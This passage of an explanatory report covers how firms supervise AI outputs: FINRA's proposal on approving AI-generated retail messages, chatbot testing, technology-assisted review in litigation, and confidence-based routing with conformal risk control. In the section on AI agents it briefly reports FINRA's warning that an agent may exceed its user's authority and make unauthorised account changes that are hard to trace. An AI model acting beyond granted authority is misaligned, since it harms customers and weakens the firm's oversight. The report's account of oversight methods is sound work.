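In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for advance approval. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA acknowledges that the requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated retail messages, partly because the standard of supervision for a message depends on how widely a firm distributes it and whether it promotes anything. The speed and volume of AI messages add to the difficulty.

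The notice also contains some evidence about individual review. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one first. FINRA's staff then review every filing, so their findings indicate how many faults remain after a qualified person has checked a text.

| Retail communications filed, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
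| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| of which from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| of which fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

So FINRA's staff found fault with roughly 17,000 communications in the first row that principals had already approved. That is a high level of residual error for a system built on individual review. But some of the faults were only technical, and most of the filings concerned investment funds, so the rate may be different for other messages. The figures also don't show what share of faults the principals caught, because FINRA has no count of the ones they corrected before filing.

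When review happens after release, a misleading page could be online for about five weeks before the firm hears from FINRA's staff. The firm has ten business days to file, and in 2025 the staff took 15 business days on average to review a communication filed after use.

Under the proposal, each firm would decide which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. It would have to write this down in procedures reasonably designed to ensure compliance, and keep evidence that it follows them. FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider:

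- the nature and complexity of the product, and how familiar the firm is with it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message
- whether it recommends or promotes something
- whether it promotes an affiliate's or another company's product
- whether it appears tailored to a particular person or group
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the method of distribution
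- any history of problems with similar messages.

For AI-generated messages, firms may also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. The three categories would remain but matter much less, because the standard for retail communications would be close to the existing one for institutional communications. A firm could review a sample of a chatbot's answers about passwords and account forms, and have the chatbot pass any request for a recommendation to a person.

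FINRA would also shift its own checking towards the messages with the most faults. Firms could publish fund rankings before filing them, because FINRA considers their 13% fault rate relatively low. New firms would have to file in advance for a full year from their first filing, instead of from the start of their membership. About 60% of first-year filers had waited at least 91 business days to file anything, which used up much of the year.

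FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, although it accepts that some messages would get less oversight. The notice gives no separate fault rate for AI-generated messages to support this forecast. A firm that wants to stop approving chatbot answers in advance would need to measure its own rate. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and the requirement for advance approval stands unless the SEC approves the change.

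### Which AI controls are binding

FINRA's *GenAI*, a new chapter in the 2026 annual oversight report, comes closer to describing quality monitoring than either rule does. It offers practices that firms "may want to consider" and creates no duties. The most common use FINRA found among its members was summarising documents and extracting information from them, so much of the advice concerns tools that customers never see. The advice still applies readily to chatbots.

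| | Binding rules | Suggestions for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | A principal approves retail communications, with exceptions | Test the tool for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy |
| Human checks | A principal reviews correspondence under written procedures | Have people validate outputs and check regularly for errors and bias |
| Records | Keep the messages, and evidence of their review | Keep logs of prompts and outputs, and record which model version ran when |
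| AI agents | The general duty to supervise applies | Decide where a person must oversee the agent, track its actions, and limit what it can do and which data it can reach |

The two columns overlap on records. A chatbot's answers to customers are communications, so a firm has to keep them even if it doesn't follow the suggestion about logs. It can choose whether to keep additional information, such as the instructions it gave the model and the version that produced each answer. Without this information, a firm that finds a wrong answer from March may not be able to reproduce the fault or tell which other customers it affected.

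Agents are harder to supervise because they act as well as write. FINRA warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that a long chain of steps can be hard to reconstruct. A firm that reads only the agent's final message to the customer could miss an unauthorised change made to the account three steps earlier.

Firms also use AI to review messages, and FINRA's wording on this has softened. Under Notice 24-09, a firm that used generative AI to review correspondence "should" have procedures covering the model's reliability and accuracy, along with model risk management, which banks use to control their statistical models. Under the 2026 chapter, such procedures "may consider" integrity, reliability and accuracy. Neither document changes the underlying duty, and a firm whose reviewing model misses complaints has still failed to capture them. It would therefore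 be unwise to read the newer wording as permission to skip the checks.

### Testing answers that vary

A chatbot is harder to test than a system with one correct output for each input. It can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and there may be many acceptable ways to word a good answer. A firm can reduce the randomness in the model so that identical questions get nearly identical answers, but customers don't ask identical questions, and earlier turns in a conversation can also change the answer.

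One remedy is to ask the same question many times. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, ten attempts have a 40% chance of finding it, and 60 have a 95% chance. Repetition is worth the effort for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as whether a customer can lose more than she invested.

Asking the same questions repeatedly is a poor way to estimate the error rate over all questions, because answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a firm asks 200 questions 60 times each, for 12,000 answers. The number of independent answers that would give the same precision is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of answers, m is the number per question, and ρ measures how alike the results for one question are. If ρ is 0, answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and all 12,000 count as independent.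 If ρ is 1, every question always succeeds or always fails, and the firm has the equivalent of 200 independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, it has the equivalent of about 390, so asking 2,000 different questions once each would give a better estimate with a sixth as many answers, provided that the questions resemble what customers ask.

Someone then has to mark the answers. Since there is no single correct text, the firm can write a rubric listing what a good answer must and must not contain. For a question about a fund, the rubric might require the right fee and a mention of the risk of loss, and forbid a promised return. Much of the list comes from Rule 2210's content standards. The firm should mark the most serious items as pass or fail instead of averaging them with the rest, because an answer that guarantees a 7% return is unlawful even if it gets nine other points right.

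Some items, such as the fee, are easy to mark. Whether an answer is "balanced" is a matter of judgement, and the filing figures suggest that principals and FINRA's staff often judge this differently. The firm therefore has to calibrate its reviewers before it can rely much on their scores. A second language model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, but it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so the firm should compare its marks with those of trained reviewers.

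The most restrictive remedy is to have the chatbot choose from a set of approved answers instead of writing its own. A principal can read 300 answers in 50 hours, at ten minutes each, and every customer then receives an answer that someone has approved. The chatbot can still choose the wrong one, such as the answer on mutual fund fees when a customer asked about share-dealing fees. But each test question has a known correct answer, so ordinary testing works again. The chatbot is less useful, however, because customers with unusual questions get a poor answer or have to wait for a person.

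A firm can restrict only some answers. It could use approved texts for fees, risks and anything promotional, have ordinary code insert account balances from its records, and let the model write freely about how to find a form. It would then sample the freely written answers most heavily and start a new count whenever the model version changes.

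## Document disclosure in litigation: proving quality by sampling

Software that sorts documents for a lawsuit is easier to test than a broker's chatbot. Most questions put to the chatbot have many acceptable answers, but the sorting software only gives a yes or no on whether the other side should get each document. Lawyers can count the wrong answers, and for more than a decade courts have let them rely on such counts instead of reading every document.

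Before a trial, each side must search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. English lawyers call this disclosure, and American lawyers call it discovery. In one American case, female employees sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. At MSL's estimate of $5 a document, reviewing them all would have cost about $15 million.

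### How the software learns what is relevant

MSL proposed to use technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software predicts how they would mark the rest. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the judge's opinion in the case, compares it to a spam filter. The plan had four steps:

1. Senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 documents, plus several thousand that they found mainly by keyword, and marked each one.
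2. The software learned from these decisions and scored the documents from 0 to 100, with the likeliest to be relevant at the top.
3. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 more documents to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones.
4. The lawyers would then read another random 2,399 documents, this time from those the software had rejected, to see whether they included anything important.

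The sample size comes from the usual margin-of-error formula. The parties wanted a margin of two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the worst case, where half of all documents are relevant, that requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 2,401 documents. A small correction for the size of the collection reduces this to 2,399. A collection ten times as large would need a sample only one or two documents larger.

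In a later version, called continuous active learning, the software shows reviewers the documents most likely to be relevant first, learns from each decision and reorders the rest. The reviewers stop when relevant documents have become rare. People still read everything that goes to the other side, but the firm checks the unread documents at the bottom of the ranking only by sampling.

### Why courts accepted it

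Peck's opinion appears to have been the first in the US to approve TAR. The employees objected to how MSL planned to use the method, not to the method in principle. Peck reasoned mainly by comparing TAR with the alternatives. He concluded that it worked better than most of them, and perhaps all, at much lower cost, and that nobody could expect it to be perfect.

But Peck refused to let MSL decide in advance how much to review. MSL wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at a cost of $200,000. He called this a "pig in a poke", since nobody yet knew how many important documents scored lower. The stopping point had to depend on test results as well as cost. MSL also agreed to show the employees the non-privileged documents it used for training and checking, including the irrelevant ones.

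Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the side producing the documents wanted to use it. *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* (2015) points out that he left open how much that side must reveal about its training documents, because the parties had already agreed on what to share.

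England followed in 2016, when Matthews (2016), in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, approved predictive coding for a case with millions of documents. Both sides wanted it, and Matthews found "no factors of any weight pointing in the opposite direction", according to *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016). Mondaq's *Acceptance of Predictive Coding in the UK Continues to Grow* reports that within months the High Court also approved it in *BCA Trading*, against one party's wishes. The rules of England's business courts now require the parties to consider such technology when they have more than 50,000 documents. Lawyers interviewed by PLC Magazine (2026) described continuous active learning as almost routine in large cases.

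### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers use three measures to decide whether a review has found enough:

- Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the review found.
- Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.
- Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a company has one million documents. Its review selects 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. To estimate how many relevant documents the review missed, a lawyer reads a random sample of 2,400 of the 900,000 discarded documents and finds 12 relevant ones. Elusion is 12 / 2,400, or 0.5%. At that rate, the review missed about 4,500 relevant documents. The collection therefore contains about 84,500 relevant documents, and recall is 80,000 / 84,500, or about 95%.

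Twelve is a small number to build on, so the estimate needs an interval. The highest plausible elusion is the rate at which a sample of 2,400 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 12 or fewer relevant documents, which is about 0.87%. The lowest is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing 12 or more, about 0.26%. The company has probably missed between 2,300 and 7,900 documents, and the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 91% to 97%. (The simpler formula used earlier for the insurer's letters gives 92% to 98%, which is slightly too favourable because it works poorly with so few relevant documents.)

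Elusion is easy to misread because a low figure can accompany poor recall. If the 100,000 selected documents had included only 4,500 relevant ones, an elusion of 0.5% would mean that the review had missed half of the relevant documents. A lawyer who hears that "99.5% of the discarded documents were irrelevant" should ask how many relevant documents the review found.

### Why the checker should not know the software's verdict

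In this example, each relevant document in the sample represents 375 missed ones. If the lawyer decides that four of the 12 are not relevant, estimated recall rises from 95% to 96%, and the company is less likely to have to search again. She could do this without being dishonest. If she knows that the software rejected every document in front of her, she will expect them to be irrelevant and may mark the close calls that way.

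An order in a price-fixing case against chicken producers sets out a way to prevent this. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, requires a validation sample of 3,000 documents:

| Where the sample comes from | Review with TAR | Manual review only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review marked relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a human reviewer rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 | none |

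The producing side mixes the 3,000 sampled documents together and removes any sign of which pile each came from and how it was marked. A lawyer who knows the case then judges them all. Because some come from the relevant pile, she cannot assume that the next one is irrelevant. To calculate recall, the parties multiply the number of documents in each pile by the share of its sample that she found relevant, then divide the result for the first pile by the total for all the piles.

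The other side receives her decision on each sampled document and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document the review missed. The order treats a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a review can pass below that range or fail above it, depending on what it missed.

The middle row of the table is important because many firms sample only the documents that the software set aside, and so never test their own reviewers. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that in litigation the same human decisions are often used to train the system, decide when to stop it and then validate it. If the reviewers misunderstand what is relevant, the software will learn their mistake, and the same reviewers will confirm it when they check the results.

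### Tests of generative AI

With a generative AI tool, a lawyer describes in writing what counts as relevant, and a language model outputs a label and reasons for each document. Nobody needs to mark thousands of training documents first.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of generative AI review and conventional review with active learning, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough. One lawyer using the generative tool Relativity aiR spent about 18 hours on the review, while a team of 24 spent about 1,123 hours on the conventional one. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents blind and found 73 relevant.

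*Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, one of the study's authors, reports that the generative tool had 88% recall and the team 64%, measured against the expert's decisions. The tool's precision was lower, at 29% against 39%, so it would have handed over more irrelevant material. Elusion was 1% for the tool and only 3% for the team, even though the team missed over a third of the relevant documents.

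The team's own quality check had implied that it found 100% of them. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the mistake becomes training data and the standard check cannot detect it. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol would probably have exposed the problem, because its sample includes documents that human reviewers rejected.

The headline comparison is less fair than it looks. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and noticed that the conventional review counted a document as found only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer agreed. The generative tool's selections needed no such agreement. With the same rule for both, the tool's advantage in recall disappears:

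| Recall, judged by the expert | Software decides alone | A contract lawyer must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 97% | 64% |
| Generative AI | 88% | 59.5% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the active learning software reached it by putting forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. But the right-hand column shows that the conventional review lost most of its relevant documents when the contract lawyers rejected documents the software had found. The expert, in turn, rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers considered relevant.

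Cormack and Grossman also trained an older type of machine-learning model on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it performed about as well as the generative tool. They helped develop that method, so they have a stake in the result, just as Relativity has a stake in the original headline claim. The study covers a single case, and the expert's sample was small, so the 95% interval for the tool's recall is wide, from 78% to 94%. The opioid litigation was famous, and a language model may do worse on a dispute that nobody has written about.

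The study does support a large saving in labour, and prices are consistent with that. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both generative AI review and on-site review by lawyers put the AI review in a lower price band per document.

The study also offers some evidence that the checker should work blind. After the blind review, the researchers showed the expert the tool's reasons for selecting 151 documents that he had rejected. He changed ten to relevant and, by Cameron's account, moved six more to borderline. Keeling thinks this suggests that the tool can help experts catch their mistakes. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the changes were correct or the tool's reasons had merely persuaded him, and that nobody gave him arguments against the documents he had accepted. Both readings fit the data. A firm can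 use the tool's reasons to improve its decisions, but it should measure recall before anyone sees those reasons.

### How courts have treated generative AI

No court had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant by the end of 2025, according to Winston Taylor's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). The first federal decision to accept it came on 30 June 2026 in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings and then let Relativity aiR make the final decisions, while people checked samples of each type of result. The plaintiffs did not challenge that use of AI, as DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) notes, so the court did not have to decide whether the tool was good enough.

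The plaintiffs instead wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all the agreed files, without the search strings, and to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking. The judge refused. She treated the tool as a form of TAR under the existing discovery plan and held that the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in what they had received, according to Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*.

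This puts the receiving side in an awkward position, because an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to discover a deficiency. Without it, the plaintiffs would need an outside clue, such as a witness who mentions an email that LinkedIn never produced. It is safer to negotiate for the figures at the start. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes how the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed to exchange their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. The *Schulte* order does not bind other courts, so another judge could require more disclosure.

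Other American rulings in 2026 dealt with confidentiality. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) reports that one court barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it. Under such an order, the parties may be unable to use a tool even if it has excellent recall.

### Why lawyers still read privileged documents

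A client can withhold a relevant document if it is privileged, for instance because it contains a lawyer's advice to the client. Firms have to find these documents among the ones selected in the review, and they are much less willing to rely on sampling for this step. In *Pyrrho*, people would still check documents for relevance or privilege, according to JD Supra's *Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding*.

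Disclosing a privileged document is harder to correct than missing a relevant one. The company can hand over a missed document later. If it discloses a privileged one, a court may order its return, but the opposing lawyers may already have read the company's legal advice. Suppose 2,000 of the 80,000 relevant documents are privileged and software recognises 95% of them. The other 100 go to the opponent, and sampling afterwards cannot undo the disclosure.

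Privilege also depends on facts that may not appear in the document. An email from a company's lawyer may give legal advice or only arrange a lunch, and a reader may need to know who received it and why. Software can still do much of the sorting. A firm can set a low threshold so that the software flags every document with a plausible claim to privilege, and lawyers can then decide on each one. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) says that a generative tool gives detailed reasons for each document, while a simpler predictive model may cost less. With either tool, the supervising lawyer has to understand how it works and what its limits are.

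### The one document that decides the case

Recall gives every relevant document the same weight. A review could find 95% of the relevant documents, most of them routine, and still miss the email in which a director admits to fixing prices. The software may even be more likely to miss such an email than a routine one, because people who know they are doing something wrong tend to avoid the obvious words and use innocuous phrases such as "do it the way we discussed".

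Sampling offers little protection against missing a particular important document. In the example of one million documents, a sample of 2,400 has about a 0.3% chance of including any given discarded document. Even if none of the sampled documents is important, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 1,100 important ones among the 900,000 discarded. A court that requires a check of every citation because a single invented case can mislead it might also worry about important documents missed this way.

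The usual reply to concerns about missed documents is that human reviewers miss them too. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite an earlier estimate that no search can in practice exceed 65% recall with 65% precision, because people agree with one another only to that extent. They report that technology-assisted review (TAR) can do considerably better. Grossman and Cormack (2011) found two TAR methods more effective than having people read every document. The TAR results came from a collection of 569,034 emails, of which at most 1.5% were relevant to any one request. Recall ranged from 69%, with 88% precision, to 87%, with 67% precision.

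The results for the contract lawyers in the Redgrave study are similar, though some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. When two professional reviewers judge the same documents independently, the documents both call relevant are typically only 16% to 35% of those that at least one calls relevant. The Redgrave expert himself missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, if his revised judgments were right.

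The lost email is a good reason to look beyond the recall figure, but not to go back to reading everything, which would cost far more and could easily miss the email too. The *Broiler Chicken* order requires the parties to consider whether the missed documents found in the sample are new and important or merely duplicates, and it applies the same test to manual review. It also lets the receiving side suggest examples for training the software. If that side suspects the director wrote something incriminating in a particular week, it can ask for a person to read all his email from that week, however the software scored it.

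## Choosing what staff read by the system's stated confidence

A firm can rank a system's outputs by the system's stated confidence that each one is right. Staff read the outputs below a threshold, and the rest take effect unread. The software that lawyers use for disclosure similarly ranks documents by likely relevance. Banks also test thresholds for transaction alerts, and a breast-screening trial sent scans to one or two readers depending on a risk score.

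Routing by confidence is meant to put reviewers' time where the errors are. It works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and a firm has to test this on its own task.

### From a good demonstration to daily use

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much reading confidence scores can save on six document tasks from financial services. Models from four families did each task in three set-ups:

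- Plain. The model simply does the task.
- Cited. The model also cites a source passage for each answer, states its confidence, and declines to answer where the document gives no support.
- Self-checking. The model does all of this, then rereads its work against the source and corrects it.

That makes 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each one three times and scored 5,093 elements in total, such as the management fee in a fund's terms. A configuration passed the demonstration bar if it got every element of one case right in one run. The production bar had four criteria:

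- Accuracy: at least 99% of elements are right, across all cases and repeats.
- Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output every time.
- Groundedness: at least 95% of the cited passages really occur in the source.
- Detectability: stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is worthless.

Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration bar, but only 32 passed the production bar. A demonstration is fairly easy to pass by luck. If a tool gets 95% of fields right and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting every field right on a 12-field document. A single run also can't show whether the tool would give the same answer if run again later.

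Accuracy was still the most common obstacle. Of the 25 configurations that passed the demonstration but failed in production, 22 missed the accuracy criterion, though only two failed on accuracy alone. Fifteen failed on detectability, eight on reproducibility and six on groundedness. Three failed only because their answers changed between runs.

Accuracy varied widely from task to task:

| Task | Documents | Plain | Cited | Self-checking |
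|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract fixed fields | Synthetic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Screen names against a list | Synthetic | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Summarise a filing | Real | 100% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Assign clients to a regulatory category | Synthetic | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Compare four filings | Real | 86.7% | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Reconcile a balance | Synthetic | 83.3% | 80.2% | 76.0% |

In the reconciliation task, models had to decide whether a closing balance followed from the opening balance and 15 to 24 transactions, and state any discrepancy. One open-weights model scored 31.9% on this task and 92.7% over all six tasks. It did about as well as a coin toss on whether the balance reconciled, and much worse on the amount of the discrepancy. A buyer who saw it guess one yes-or-no answer correctly could easily have missed this weakness.

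The scoring for real filings was lenient. Ahuja used a program to check only whether each cited passage or number occurred in the filing, so a summary could score 100% and still mislead. Even so, no configuration passed the production bar on either task with real filings. All 32 passes came from the four tasks with synthetic documents.

### Half the reading, with an error limit that usually held

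Ahuja then asked what share of the elements a person would still have to read to keep the remaining errors to 1%. For each configuration, Ahuja set a confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| | Share to read | Stayed within 1% | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cited | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

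The cited set-up broke the error tolerance in three of 20 configurations and self-checking in four. A difference of one is very little evidence about which is safer, so the claim in the paper's abstract that only self-checking fails to hold the tolerance needs qualifying. Self-checking also took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Ahuja calculated the least reading that would have been enough if someone had known in advance where the errors were. For self-checking this was 47%, but the thresholds sent only 44% to reviewers, which is another sign that some thresholds let too much through.

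The 100% figure for plain tools is more an assumption than a finding. Ahuja counts every output as needing review because, without a stated confidence, a reviewer has no basis for choosing which outputs to read. But the plain tools made no errors in extracting fixed fields. Even without confidence scores, a firm could check a random sample to confirm that errors are rare, and then no longer read every field.

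The 49% is an average over very different tasks. Field extraction probably needed almost no reading and reconciliation a lot, so a firm shouldn't assume from this figure that it can halve its own reading.

Ahuja is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the two bars reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. The sample is small. A script wrote the synthetic documents around answers it had already chosen, which makes the answer key more reliable but the documents cleaner than real ones. One key was still wrong because it put a client above certain size limits when the client fell just below them. As a result, two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared to make no errors because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's automatic checks all missed the error, which came to light only because a result looked implausible.

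### Calibration and ranking

To measure confidence calibration, a firm can group its test outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Suppose a system gives 600 outputs a confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. It gives another 400 a confidence of 80%, and 70% of them are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is 7 points.

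Language models tend to overstate their confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 for other models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that developers can also train models to be better calibrated. But among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always do better.

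Overconfidence alone doesn't prevent a firm from using stated confidence to choose what staff read, because a firm that knows answers marked "98%" are right 82% of the time can adjust for it. It matters more whether wrong answers tend to have lower stated confidence than right ones. If wrong answers are spread evenly across confidence levels, reading the least confident answers first finds no more errors than reading at random, even when average confidence matches average accuracy.

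The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Ahuja used for detectability. The curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that would pass at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 99%, 95% and 80%, and two wrong ones have 90% and 70%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking no better than chance gives 0.5.

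Ahuja's cited set-up averaged 0.63, below the pass mark of 0.70, and only 0.52 for summaries. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. A firm that read only those models' least confident answers could catch fewer errors than one that picked answers at random.

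One remedy is to add evidence from outside the model. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) points out that many errors in reading documents come from problems the model cannot observe, such as an illegible scan. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues tested external signals for OCBC, a bank in Singapore, on public sets of invoices and advertising orders. Their program checks whether the text is legible, whether the value sits where that field normally appears, whether net plus tax equals gross, and whether a second model reads the same value.

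The models' own confidence signals had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74, and the added checks raised it to between 0.90 and 0.99. If up to 10% of unread fields could contain errors, staff could leave at most 7% of fields unread using the models' own signals, and 49% to 72% with the added checks. A 10% limit is loose for a bank, though, since Jin and colleagues call a single wrong account number a critical error. They also found that asking the same model five times was no better than asking for its confidence once, because it often repeated the same mistake.

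Two practical problems can spoil even a good ranking. First, many outputs may share the same score. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found that stated confidence took only one to 13 distinct values in each of their 25 tests. If 400 outputs all have a confidence of 95%, a firm must read all of them or none. Second, the score's usefulness can depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probability a model gave to the words of its answer instead of asking it for a percentage. For the same answers, the average AUROC changed from 0.57 to 0.76 with different prompts. A firm should therefore test the score with the exact prompt it will use.

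### The trade-off between risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of outputs that take effect unread, and risk is the error rate among them. A higher threshold reduces coverage and, if the ranking is good, reduces risk as well. This invented test has 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and assumes that reviewers correct every error they read:

| Staff read outputs with confidence below | Outputs read | Errors left | Error rate among unread outputs | Residual error, all outputs |
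|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 100 | 28 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 85% | 200 | 15 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 300 | 8 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 98% | 400 | 5 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The last two columns divide the same errors by different totals. At a 95% threshold, a firm could truthfully say that fewer than 1% of all its outputs are wrong, but not that fewer than 1% of its unread outputs are. A contract or policy with a 1% limit should specify which total the limit applies to.

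The residual error rates in the table also depend heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. The 300 outputs they read contain 42 errors. If they catch only 60%, as in the earlier example of the insurer's letters, they miss about 17, and residual error is 2.5% instead of 0.8%. Most of the remaining errors would then be in outputs that reviewers had read.

When a system is wrong more often than the limit allows, staff must read some of its outputs. Kotte (2026) explains in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the limit for unread outputs is α, staff must read at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all outputs. They can reach this minimum only if every output they read is wrong. In Ahuja's reconciliation task, about 20% of elements were wrong, so a 1% limit would require staff to read at least 19% of all elements, even with perfect ranking.

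Ranking answers by a model's actual confidence can mean holding back many more of them than a perfect ranking would. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B got 22.3% of questions wrong. A confidence threshold reduced the error rate to 5.4% of the answers given, but it held back 71% of answers. A perfect ranking would have achieved the same error rate by holding back 18%.

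### Conformal risk control

A threshold that looks good in a test may owe something to luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple correction. For errors that either happen or don't, a firm chooses the lowest threshold at which

(errors left + 1) / (test outputs + 1) ≤ the limit.

A threshold of 95% gives (8 + 1) / 1,001, or 0.9%, which is within a 1% limit. A threshold of 85% gives 16 / 1,001, or 1.6%, which is too high, so 95% is the lowest threshold in the table that qualifies.

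The extra 1 counts the next live output as an unread error. If that output comes from the same source as the test outputs, each of the 1,001 outputs was equally likely to come last. Its chance of being an unread error is then no higher, on average, than the share of such errors in the whole group, which the rule keeps within 1%. This holds however the model works and whether or not its confidence is well calibrated. If the score is useless, the limit still holds, but staff have to read almost everything.

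The rule requires a measure that can never get worse as staff read more. The number of errors left qualifies because reading another output never adds an error. But the error rate among unread outputs can get worse. If staff read one more output and it is correct, the rate rises slightly, from eight errors in 700 to eight in 699. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail by a wide margin for measures that can both rise and fall, so a firm that wants to limit the error rate among unread outputs needs a different procedure.

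### Why a later batch can still exceed 1%

The guarantee holds on average over both the test set and the new output, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, so it does not cap the error rate in any particular month. Even if the true residual error rate is 0.9%, a batch of 1,000 outputs has about a 29% chance of containing more than ten errors.

The true rate may also be above 1%, because the test set may by chance have contained unusually few errors. Eight errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.35% to 1.6%. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tests a similar rule, with a 10% limit on errors among unread fields, on 13,859 fields that a language model extracted from 800 receipts. The error rate averaged 9.6%, but it exceeded 10% in 19 of 40 random divisions of the receipts into test and live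 data.

A firm can demand more certainty, but its staff will then have to read more outputs. To be 95% confident that the true residual error at a given threshold is no more than 1%, it can allow at most four errors in 1,000 test outputs. Even the last row of the table, with 400 outputs read and five errors left, narrowly misses this standard. If the firm tries several thresholds, it must also allow for the chance that one of them passes by luck. In Gurram's study, the practical rule let 32% of fields through unread, while the strictest guarantee let through only 6%.

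Gurram also found that the rule is easy to misapply. Fields from one receipt tend to be right or wrong together, which cut the effective size of the test set roughly in half. A firm should therefore draw whole documents at random and keep each document's fields together when it splits its data. It should also use different fields to build the confidence score and to set the threshold. Using the same fields for both, with one flexible scoring model, pushed errors to 12.7% and broke the 10% limit in 95% of the splits.

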